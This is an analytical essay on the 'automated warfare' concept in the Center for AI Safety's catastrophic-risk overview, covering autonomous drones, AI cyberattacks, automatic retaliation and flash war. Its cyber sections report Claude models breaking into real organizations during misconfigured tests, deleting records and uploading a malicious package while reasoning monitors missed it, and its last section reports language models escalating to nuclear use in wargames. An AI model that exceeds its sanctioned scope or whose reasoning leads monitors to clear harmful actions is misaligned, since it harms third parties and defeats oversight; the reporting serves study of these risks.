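# "Automated warfare" in the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic AI risks

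## What "automated warfare" means in the paper and elsewhere

Automated warfare is warfare in which machines take over work that soldiers and officers used to do, from watching a jungle trail to deciding when to strike back. The phrase has no settled definition. Since 1969, writers have applied it, or close variants of it, to sensor networks, drones, computerized command posts and runaway exchanges of fire between machines. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use it in the last sense in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, where they warn that competition between militaries could lead to a kind of war in which "accidents can spiral out of control before humans have the chance to intervene."

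The three authors worked at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit. Dan Hendrycks, its director, is a machine learning researcher who also created MMLU, a leading test of language models. In a footnote, the authors explain that they usually write for empirical AI researchers but used imagery, stories and a simplified style here to reach everyone. They ask what could go wrong and describe many possible catastrophes, acknowledging that some are more likely than others and that some could not happen together. They do not estimate the probability of an automated war.

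Hendrycks and colleagues sort the dangers by cause. Malicious use is the intentional cause, as when terrorists use AI to design a pathogen. The AI race is the "environmental/structural" cause, because competition pushes countries and companies to deploy unsafe systems even though nobody is better off for it. Organizational risks are accidental, as when a laboratory leaks a dangerous model. Rogue AIs are the internal cause, because the system itself pursues goals its makers did not want and resists control.

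"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" places automated warfare under the AI race, even though the disaster it describes begins with an accident. The paper attributes the decision to connect a faulty warning system to a weapon, with no person in between, to fear of what a rival is doing. Better engineering would make false alarms rarer but would not reduce that fear. The arms-race framing is the view of military AI as a contest in which each side must keep up, although all would be safer if none did.

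### The three uses of the phrase

Section 3.1 of the Overview covers the military half of the AI race. It starts with lethal autonomous weapons, defined as weapons that can identify, target and kill without human intervention. The authors argue that such weapons could outfight people, that militaries have already begun to use them, and that leaders who no longer risk their own soldiers will go to war more readily. The section then covers cyberwarfare. AI could make attacks on power grids and water systems more common and harder to trace, so a victim might hit back at the wrong country. Section 3.1.3, "Automated Warfare", moves from weapons to decision-making. In the last part, the authors argue that a government facing defeat may go along with all this, accepting a risk of human extinction to avoid losing.

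"Automated warfare" has three uses in the paper. In the executive summary, it broadly means the kind of war that autonomous weapons and AI cyberwarfare together make possible. As the heading of section 3.1.3, it has a narrower meaning, the transfer of military decisions to AI systems, above all the decision to retaliate. It is also the title of the short story that closes section 3.1.

The broad and narrow senses of "automated warfare" only partly overlap. In the summary, automated warfare includes drones and cyberattacks. In the body, drones and cyberattacks have their own sub-sections, and the danger described in 3.1.3, the sub-section on automated warfare, could exist without either of them. A computer that reads radar signals and has permission to launch ordinary missiles would be enough. The number of killer drones in service is therefore good evidence about automated warfare in the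 broad sense but has little bearing on the narrow one.

### The six claims and the story

In section 3.1.3 Hendrycks and colleagues make six claims:

1. AI speeds up combat until people cannot keep pace, and this pushes militaries to hand AI still more of the decisions.
2. If several countries let computers retaliate automatically, a false alarm could grow into full-scale war before anyone steps in; the authors point to MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency system for blocking cyberattacks that might one day have struck back unaided.
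3. History shows the danger, because in September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and an AI in his place could have set off a nuclear war.
4. AI-controlled defences could produce a "flash war", a spiral of automated attacks and counter-attacks too fast for people to stop, much as trading algorithms fed the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010.
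5. Commanders could escape blame for war crimes by pointing to a failure in their machines.
6. Fast-changing weapons make it hard to judge who would win, so states may start wars that they wrongly expect to gain from.

The claims about blame and about misjudged strength would hold even in a slow war. The other four form a single argument about speed. In this argument, AI and faster weapons shorten decision time, which is the time between a warning and the last moment when a response is still useful. Short decision time tempts governments into automatic retaliation, in which a system launches a counter-attack on its own when it detects an attack. Automatic retaliation on several sides then makes a flash war possible.

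In the story, military officials begin by giving AI systems intelligence about an opponent's arms and strategy and asking for the most promising plan. The systems prove reliably better at this than people, so the officials give them more influence, while international tension rises. Then a new technology makes attacks faster and stealthier. The officials fear a surprise attack that would leave them no chance to respond, and they reluctantly let AI control more and more of the retaliation. For years they had insisted on a human in the loop, meaning that a person had to approve a given action before a system could take it, but they now phase this out. They know that a malfunction could start a war and would prefer that every country automated less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back.

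One day a single system mistakenly detects an attack and instantly launches a counter-attack. The other side's systems retaliate, and the retaliation continues in waves. The people responsible struggle to find the cause because the systems are opaque. By the time they realize how the war started, it is over, with devastating consequences for both sides.

The story describes automated warfare in the narrow sense, without killer robots or hackers. Nobody in it is reckless, and no AI rebels. It names no country or weapon and does not specify whether the war is nuclear. The story depends mainly on two assumptions, that a government would let a machine launch a major attack on a single unconfirmed warning and that its opponent would have done the same. If only one side had automated its retaliation, a false alarm could still cause a terrible attack, but people on the other side would decide what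 came next, and the exchange would slow to their pace. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" addresses the first assumption by recommending that people keep the final word on key decisions and that nuclear-armed countries make clear that only a human may order a launch.

The story also shows why "automated" and "autonomous" should be distinguished, although many writers use them interchangeably. In common engineering usage, a process is automated when a step that people once performed now runs without them, often by a fixed rule. A machine is autonomous when it chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. An alarm wired to a missile launcher is automated but has almost no autonomy, while a drone that picks its own victims is autonomous even if human generals run the rest of the war as before. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly use "autonomous" for weapons and "automated" for warfare and retaliation,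 but one of their captions describes drone swarms as "automated weapons" that could "autonomously hunt" people.

### The argument in CAIS's other publications

The Center for AI Safety has made the same argument to other audiences without always calling it "automated warfare". Its web summary of the paper is much shorter. The summary keeps autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, automated retaliation, "flash wars" and the choice of extinction over defeat, but omits the paper's story and the phrase "automated warfare". The center's newsletter announcing the paper also omits the phrase, and mentions only "lethal accidents that spiral out of control".

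Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which CRC Press published with a 2025 imprint, keeps the phrase. Its first chapter reprints section 3.1 almost word for word, including the heading and the story. But the review questions for the section on the book's website, titled *AI Race*, use the phrase differently. One question asks for two reasons why automated warfare could make military conflict more likely. The model answer gives automatic retaliation and the reduced scrutiny leaders face when they do not have to risk soldiers' lives. In the Overview, the second reason is a claim about lethal autonomous weapons, made two sub-sections before the one on automated warfare.

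"Automated warfare" covers two different dangers. One is that a leader may choose to start a war because it would lose them fewer votes. The other is that a machine could retaliate against a false alarm and start a war that nobody chose. Evidence for one danger doesn't prove the other, and the remedies differ too. For example, requiring a person to approve every counter-attack would not restrain a leader who wants to fight.

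### Older and rival uses

The idea of automating battle is much older than the current worry about AI. On 14 October 1969, General William Westmoreland, then Chief of Staff of the US Army, told the Association of the United States Army that the country should be no more than ten years away from "the automated battlefield". Two days later, Senator Barry Goldwater put the address into the Congressional Record (1969) and recommended it to colleagues who wanted to know what the Army of the next decade would look like.

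In *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, Westmoreland is mainly concerned with finding the enemy. He explained that the Army in Vietnam had plenty of firepower and helicopters but could not locate an enemy who hid in the jungle. He proposed covering large areas with ground sensors, radar and aerial surveillance, using computers to help evaluate the intelligence, and passing targets over data links to automated fire control. An army that always knew where its enemy was, and could fire there at once, would no longer need large forces to pin that enemy in place. Westmoreland expected Americans to applaud inventions that would "replace wherever possible the man with the machine", but he also saw a continuing need for skilled soldiers and mobile troops. The system he described connected remote sensing to guns but left people in command, and was meant to help a commander make sound and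 timely decisions. Gizmodo connects the forecast with Igloo White, a Vietnam-era sensor system whose readings could bring in air strikes, and points out that the system did not spare the United States from sending ground troops.

Donald Christiansen, a former editor of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, gave a very different account of the speech in a column for IEEE-USA. He wrote that Westmoreland had described a battlefield without people, where robots fought robots while human observers from each side watched at a safe distance and overrode them when necessary. The reprinted speech contains no such description, and its machines belong to one side and target enemy soldiers. Christiansen's account is closer to the work of Frank Barnaby, a British nuclear physicist whom he cites in the same column and may have confused with Westmoreland. According to a Publishers Weekly notice of Barnaby's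 1980s book *The Automated Battlefield*, Barnaby believed that war could become completely automated within 20 or 30 years, fought by machines and computerized missiles without direct human intervention. The 30 years ended about a decade ago, and people still direct wars.

Christiansen uses "automated warfare" to mean unmanned vehicles, and the examples in the IEEE-USA column range from the Navy's mine-hunting boats to the Predator drone. A remote pilot decides when a Predator fires its missiles, so it is not a lethal autonomous weapon by the Overview's standard, and it has nothing to do with automatic retaliation. The column's reading list does include one item closer to the Overview's usage, a 2015 talk by Andrew Lichterman titled "Automated Warfare, Weapons Modernization, and Nuclear War Risk", which linked the phrase to nuclear danger eight years before CAIS used it.

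In *The Pentagon's Next Project*, a 2020 article in The Nation, Michael Klare observed that robotic sentries and drones were so far only replacing standard weapons on conventional battlefields, and reserved the term "automated war" for the more ambitious step of replacing generals. The article is about Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a Pentagon plan to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. Klare describes an Army exercise in Germany that August in which one program, Prometheus, searched satellite images for targets. A second, SHOT, matched each target with the best available weapon and sent the firing coordinates to the artillery's data system, where human commanders could accept or ignore the recommendation. Klare expected that in a real war, with far less time to think, commanders would leave everything to the machines.

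This is closest to the narrow sense in the Overview, which it predates by three years. Klare also starts with shrinking decision time and ends with escalation. In his scenario, JADC2 misinterprets an enemy move after a local clash and orders an all-out attack, perhaps a nuclear one. But Klare worries about one country's system, trained by officers who habitually plan for the worst, which can start the catastrophe even if the enemy has automated nothing. In the CAIS scenario, disaster comes quickly because two automated militaries react to each other.

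Reynolds (2022), in *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding*, found that work on JADC2 at the time consisted mostly of cloud computing and getting the services to share data, although the implementation plan was secret. Reynolds reads Westmoreland's speech as an early version of the same wish, for a commander who sees everything and decides quickly, and traces that wish through later American programs. The Strategic Computing Initiative spent about a billion dollars over a decade from the early 1980s, partly on AI advice for naval commanders, with mixed results. The Army's Future Combat System came next, and in 2012 the research organization RAND judged it largely a failure. This record is a reason to discount Pentagon promises about automated command, but Reynolds concedes that AI has improved a great deal since those programs, so the record cannot settle what current systems can do.

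The phrase also appears in the wider literature on AI risk, with little explanation. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short consensus paper in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) write that AI could "facilitate automated warfare, customized mass manipulation, and pervasive surveillance", especially in the hands of a few powerful actors, but they do not define the term. Its place beside manipulation and surveillance suggests a tool that the powerful use on purpose, which would be malicious use in the Overview's scheme, and nothing in the sentence points to false alarms or escalation. Bengio and colleagues later argue that militaries may have to deploy AI widely and cut back on human checks or lose out to competitors, which is the Overview's structural argument, but they do not use the words "automated warfare" when making it.

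## Autonomous weapons and AI cyberattacks as routes to war

The Overview opposes autonomous weapons mostly because leaders may be more willing to go to war if superior machines do the killing and they lose fewer soldiers. Hendrycks and colleagues do not consider such weapons a catastrophe in themselves, but think the weapons could lead to one.

### Machines against pilots

To show that machines may become "vastly superior", *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites a series of virtual dogfights in 2020 in which an AI agent beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0. The score comes from five rounds against one person, and in a simulator the software doesn't have to do much of the work of a real fight, such as finding an aircraft with imperfect sensors and working out whose it is. This is good evidence that software can out-fly a pilot under those conditions, but it has little bearing on whether software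 can tell a soldier from a bystander.

The argument may not depend on superior machines, because militaries could hand over the decision to kill well before machines are any better at it than people. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that remote-controlled weapons need human operators and are vulnerable to jamming, and that autonomous weapons could overcome both limits. A drone that kills less reliably than a skilled operator is still useful if the enemy has cut the operator's radio link.

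### Libya and Israel

The Overview's main example of delegated killing is Libya, where it says fully autonomous drones were "likely first used on the battlefield" in March 2020. It describes a drone hunting down retreating forces without human oversight. The source is a March 2021 report by the UN panel of experts on Libya. Rešlová's teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints the relevant paragraphs.

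The panel's wording is less definite than the Overview's. It attributed the attacks on convoys and retreating fighters to "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", with the Turkish-built Kargu-2 quadcopter as an example, and to "other loitering munitions", which circle an area until they find a target. Remote pilots ordinarily fly unmanned combat aircraft, so the "or" does not make clear which weapon hit whom. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were capable of attacking without a data link to an operator, but it did not specify whether they had a link at the time.

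Experts disagree about the passage. In a Verge article that Rešlová also reprints, the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the weapons used machine learning to find their targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 can work autonomously "but we don't necessarily know if it was". The article also credits the drones with "significant casualties" among the retreating forces, but in the panel's text those words directly follow a mention of Pantsir air-defence systems and seem to refer to them. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, likewise found no firm statement in the UN report that such weapons had killed anyone.

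The panel did not call the event a first, either. The Center for AI Safety's website describes a Kargu-2 in Libya as "the first reported use of a lethal autonomous weapon", which is safer than the paper's wording because it claims only that no earlier use had been reported. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* makes a still narrower claim, that this was the first time a UN report noted the use of autonomous weapons. Under a broad definition of such weapons, all of these dates are decades too late. Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s to loiter for up to nine hours and dive on any air-defence radar it detected. The evidence from Libya shows that an army had probably fielded weapons able to choose their own targets by 2020, but not that one of them killed a person unsupervised.

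The Israeli example is even less specific. Hendrycks and colleagues write that in May 2021 the Israel Defense Forces used the world's first AI-guided armed drone swarm in combat. The Center for AI Safety is again more cautious, calling it "the first reported swarm", and adds that Israel used the drones to locate, identify and attack militants. Neither account mentions who decided to fire. If an officer approved each strike, the swarm was not a lethal autonomous weapon by the Overview's definition.

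### The Zaporizhzhia strike

Much stronger evidence came three years after the paper. On 24 August 2026 the New York Times, citing Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, reported that AI alone had guided a drone that killed three people during a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) gave an early count of two dead and nine wounded.

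According to a summary of the findings by the Russian news outlet Meduza (2026), the drone, a Molniya, flew in a group of about six. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars inside such drones. They believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and that the drone stays on course using stored images of the terrain. As it gets close, it picks its final target on its own, using its training to recognize objects such as propane tanks.

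According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded before reaching the tanks. If the investigators are right, software selected a tank as the target, but the drone missed it and killed three people the software had not selected. This differs from the Overview's description of drones that hunt human targets "with high precision".

There is little doubt about the deaths, and it is fairly certain that nobody was steering the drones by radio, since they had no antennas and similar drones had already appeared. On 1 July, BlackSeaNews' *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* (2026) described a Molniya drone without a control antenna that had hit a target in Ukraine. Two days later, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) warned that the new drones might evade conventional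 drone detectors.

The claim that the drone chose its own target is less secure. It depends on Ukrainian experts' reading of the code, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The Times reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. I still think the evidence here is much stronger than in the Libyan case, because investigators had hardware and code to examine. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea, where Meduza found no reports of deaths.

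The strike also shows how much practice has changed since August 2021, when the International Committee of the Red Cross told the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons that militaries mostly used them against certain military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. The strike met almost none of these conditions, since the drones attacked a petrol station in a city and nobody could call them back.

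### Accountability

The Overview warns that commanders could blame machines for war crimes. That excuse would be weak in Zaporizhzhia because, on the investigators' account, people chose the petrol station, trained the software to look for certain objects and launched drones that they could not recall. A commander could blame the software for hitting a building, but that would not explain why the drone was flying at fuel tanks in a city. The person who picked the station would have to answer for whether it was a lawful target.

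The drone's minicomputer was unencrypted, so experts could see the terrain images and the kinds of target it would attack. A human pilot would leave no such record of their intentions. But the file doesn't show which officer sent the drone, and the next version may well be encrypted.

The overview's concern is more serious when software mistakes a person for a target. Kallenborn gives the example of a targeting system that classifies a child in the street as a soldier. Nobody would have intended that death, and prosecutors of war crimes usually have to prove intent or knowledge. Kallenborn also observed that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether it is flying itself or following an operator. A commander could therefore blame the machine for something a person did, and investigators without the drone's records would struggle to disprove it.

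### The cost of starting a war

The claim that safer soldiers would lead to more wars is the most important step in the argument and has the least evidence behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the finding that public support for continuing a war tends to fall as it drags on and casualties rise, but that finding concerns wars already under way, not decisions to start one.

The argument also assumes that the other side cannot hit back. A country under attack by machines can still fire on the attacker's soldiers, bases and cities, and those deaths would bring the "body bags" that "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" expects to disappear. A leader who foresees this has the same reasons for caution as before. The argument works best for a strong state attacking an opponent that cannot reach it, but remotely piloted drones already allow such attacks. Autonomy adds scale, because the attacker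 no longer needs an operator for each weapon or a radio link that the enemy can jam.

Defenders can also get cheap autonomous weapons, and could use them to inflict heavier losses on an invader. An invader who wants to hold territory will probably still need people on the ground, much as the United States still sent troops to Vietnam despite its Igloo White sensors. Leaders also differ in how much they fear casualties. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with a large conventional army and kept fighting through very heavy losses, so fear of losing soldiers evidently did little to deter it.

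Libya gives the paper's argument some support. The UN panel described the earlier fighting there as a low-technology conflict in which both sides prioritized avoiding casualties. Turkish drones, jammers and other advanced equipment then "turned the tide" for the government in Tripoli, whose forces had gone on the offensive. Remote weapons seem to have made fighters who had been trying to avoid casualties more willing and able to attack. But this happened during an existing war, as did the Israeli and Ukrainian cases, so none of them shows a government starting a war because machines would do the fighting.

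More frequent wars might also be less deadly. The Overview says that autonomous weapons could be more precise, and in a 2013 UN report, special rapporteur Christof Heyns noted the view that they might save lives on all sides. I think the Overview's claim that these weapons make war more likely is plausible for one-sided wars against weak opponents, but much less plausible for wars between countries that can seriously hurt each other.

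### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the victim of an AI cyberattack could retaliate against the wrong country. They expect AI to make attacks cheaper and harder to trace. Attackers who can hide would have less to fear from retaliation, so they might attack more often.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites a 2015 attack as its example of physical damage. A Russian military unit hacked Ukraine's power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. The attack does prove, as the paper says, that hackers can reach infrastructure. But the paper also says that such attacks are acts of war and "elicit a full military response", and Ukraine, which was already fighting Russian-backed forces in its east, did not respond to the blackout with a full-scale war. An attack that killed thousands might be different, but even a successful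 attack on a power grid by a known enemy does not lead automatically to war.

The overview's claims about hidden attackers are also in tension, because stealth encourages attacks only if victims hold back when they are unsure who is responsible, but leads to mistaken retaliation only if they don't. Both could happen with different governments, but an attacker cannot count on stealth to protect it from a victim that retaliates on suspicion. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on how much proof a government demands before it acts.

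### AI attacks in 2025 and 2026

The prediction that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper has held up well. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at a pace no human team could match. The attackers relied mostly on widely available tools, which suggests that less well-funded groups could carry out similar attacks.

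People still made the important decisions. Anthropic estimates that they stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from studying a network to breaking into it. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its work. The attackers were spying, and Anthropic did not report any damage to infrastructure.

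The case counts against the prediction about hidden attackers. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", and took about ten days to map its extent, ban accounts and notify the organizations affected. Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing because they used its commercial AI service. However, it did not publish its evidence for the attribution, which another government would want to see before acting. An attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on private computers would not leave records with any AI company.

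Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so attackers have continued to use AI services whose providers can monitor them.

The Overview's cyber section leaves out the possibility that an AI could attack a victim nobody ordered it to attack. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, and went on to download user data in bulk and delete records.

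A victim looking only at its own systems could easily have taken this for a deliberate attack. If a military's hacking tool made the same mistake, the victim could correctly attribute the incident to that military and still misread its intentions.

The incidents also show that such a mistake can stay hidden for months. One took place in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed it and the company found it only in August, even though the models had not tried to conceal what they did. The conditions were unusual because the testers had told the models to attack something and had switched off the safeguards used in released versions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but a military would be using its models to carry out attacks.

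### AI for cyberdefence

Hendrycks and colleagues leave open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. As one remedy for the AI race, the Center for AI Safety proposes using AI for cyberdefence, such as better anomaly detection, in which software learns what normal activity looks like and flags intruders who depart from it. In their chapter on malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues add that such detectors must withstand attackers trying to fool them.

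Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this sort of behaviour. But a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to classify its actions as harmless.

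Another defence is to remove the flaws that attackers exploit. Formal verification does this by proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified for every input the proof covers, while ordinary testing tries only some of them. This used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Many programs share such libraries, so one proof can protect many users.

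EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover only particular ways into the code, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one kind of computer. Within those limits, they rule out crashes and memory errors. They cannot stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, as the spies of 2025 did, and they would not have corrected the misconfigured tests. Power stations and water plants often run old, unverified software that their owners can be slow to replace.

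On this evidence, AI has made both attack and defence easier, and the Overview's uncertainty about which gains more is still reasonable. For reducing the risk of war, detection has an advantage over proofs because it can also help identify the attacker. But identification takes time. Mapping the 2025 campaign took about ten days, and discovering the January incident took months. A government can wait that long if people decide when to retaliate, but a system like MonsterMind would not have waited if it had gained the power to strike back by itself.

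## Shrinking decision time, automatic retaliation and flash war

A government can spend ten days identifying an attacker only if it can wait that long to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to leave less time than that, through a feedback loop. Sensors collect more information than commanders can read, so militaries use AI to sort it. This lets them act faster, which forces their opponents to decide faster too. People become the slowest part of the process, so militaries hand more decisions to AI, and combat speeds up again. Eventually people may be unable to follow the battle well enough to direct it.

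The argument that shrinking decision time leads to automation is most convincing where a delay of seconds is fatal. Warships have for decades carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too late. Decisions to start or widen a war are different, since a leader can usually take an hour to think. The main exception is a response to a nuclear first strike, which could destroy a country's leaders and missiles before it can retaliate.

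Decision time can also shrink for reasons other than AI. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, as it did in the 1960s. But in *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe a worry that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones will leave much less warning. An earlier version of their study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), quotes two American strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might therefore need an automated response system based on AI. In this case new weapons shorten decision time and AI is the proposed remedy, so slowing down military AI would not remove the pressure.

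AI might lengthen decision time by detecting attacks earlier and more accurately. A country can also avoid most of the pressure to decide quickly by having weapons that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, because it can then retaliate hours later. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) recommends strengthening such forces, partly to make automation less tempting.

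### From a false alarm to a war

In the Overview's story, a single false alarm starts a war between two automated militaries. The alarm triggers a real counter-attack, which the other side's sensors correctly detect, so making those sensors more accurate would not help.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much human review might matter. Suppose each side has one serious false alarm per decade, or 0.2 a year in total, and people catch 95 percent of them before anyone launches.

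| Illustrative arrangement | Expected wrongful launches a year | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| People review alarms on both sides | 0.01 | 100 years |
| People review alarms on one side only | 0.105 | 10 years |
| Nobody reviews alarms | 0.2 | 5 years |

Removing review from both sides makes wrongful launches 20 times as frequent. Removing it from only one side causes about half of that increase, so a country's own caution gives it only limited protection.

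The result depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers catch 95 percent of false alarms. Schwartz and Horowitz warn of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer too much, and a reviewer with two minutes to decide may accept what the screen shows. If reviewers caught only half of the false alarms, there would be 0.1 wrongful launches a year. An AI that made false alarms 20 times rarer would fully offset the loss of human review, but a country that used such an AI and kept its reviewers would be safer than with either alone.

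### MonsterMind

Hendrycks and colleagues cite MonsterMind as evidence that governments are already willing to let computers retaliate, but they have since weakened their claim about the program. Their June 2023 text said the National Security Agency had it and that it would automatically launch a retaliatory cyberattack. The revised paper says only that it was in development and might retaliate in the future.

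The public account came from Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, in a 2014 interview with *Wired*. He objected to automatic retaliation because attackers can route their traffic through computers in innocent countries. If Snowden was right, an actual agency had considered automatic retaliation, but his account does not show that it ever let a computer strike back. Blocking hostile traffic is a much smaller step than counter-attacking, because a mistaken block mostly harms the defender's own users and is easy to undo.

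### Petrov and the Soviet launch procedure

The Overview says that Soviet protocol in September 1983 was to treat the satellite warning as a real attack, and that a nuclear counterstrike would probably have followed if Stanislav Petrov had passed the warning on. This probably overstates how close war was. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His report would have gone to senior officers and then to the political leadership, who could also check ground-based radars. Those radars showed none of the five missiles that the satellites had reported.

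When Petrov received an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither Moscow nor Washington would decide to use nuclear weapons based on data from a single system. Russia has an obvious interest in saying so, and frightened leaders may not follow procedure. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner weeks before Petrov's false alarm, and relations with the United States were very bad. Schwartz and Horowitz make the more defensible claim that a report from Petrov *could* have led to an order to retaliate.

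The Soviet Union's semi-automatic launch system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, was designed more cautiously than the AI that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine in Petrov's place. Once switched on, it monitored for radiation, tremors and pressure changes from a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch. Petrov's alarm would have failed the first check, since nothing had exploded. The 1983 incident is a good argument against launching on one sensor's data, but engineers can program a machine to require confirmation, just as a manual can require it of an officer.

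Another Soviet computer, VRYAN, did add to the danger that year. It estimated the risk of an American first strike, and the Soviets fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears. *Out of the Loop* links the resulting bias to the scare over Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise during which the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces. VRYAN had only an advisory role, and people made every decision in that episode.

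### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost a trillion dollars in minutes, according to the Overview, and then quickly recovered. US market regulators explained the crash in a joint report that September. An investment company had begun selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures through an algorithm that set its pace by trading volume and ignored price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the company's algorithm sold faster, while many other buyers withdrew. Futures prices stopped falling when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned and prices recovered.

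Hendrycks and colleagues cite the crash as an example of an error that escalated. According to the regulators, though, the main programs did what their owners had set them to do, and the crash came from how they interacted. This makes the comparison more worrying, because a flash war could start without a false alarm, from the interaction of two sensible sets of rules. Rival militaries could not test for this in advance, because they will not share their rules with each other.

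The five-second trading pause is harder to reproduce in war. The exchange could stop all its traders at once, and exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades, but nobody can pause two opposing armies or undo a missile strike. Each country could limit its own systems, for example by capping how many weapons a system may fire before a person approves more, or by building in a delay before a second counter-attack. A hotline would help only if the systems acted slowly enough for leaders to use it.

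The size of each counter-attack matters as much as its speed. If each is half as large as the attack before it, even an instant exchange soon dies out, but if each is twice as large, ten rounds turn one shot into about a thousand. A flash war requires fast counter-attacks that do not shrink, so capping their size can prevent one even where nobody can slow the machines.

Distance also limits how fast a war can escalate. Computers can exchange cyberattacks in seconds, and drones facing each other across a border can fight within minutes. Intercontinental missiles take much longer to reach their targets. People would have time to understand a nuclear exchange, but they could not stop the first wave because missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

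### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how language models make decisions in simulated crises. According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that most models escalated in wargames between invented nations. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict, and in rare cases it ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

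In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Without seeing the other side's choice, each then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence but never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

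Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a less severe action that an accident escalated to all-out war, although some of Payne's footnotes describe these outcomes as GPT-5.2's own choices. These accidents are fairly close to the kind that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, except that the models had already chosen to fight some kind of nuclear war.

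The rules encouraged escalation, however. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. An all-out attack ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. Payne concedes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

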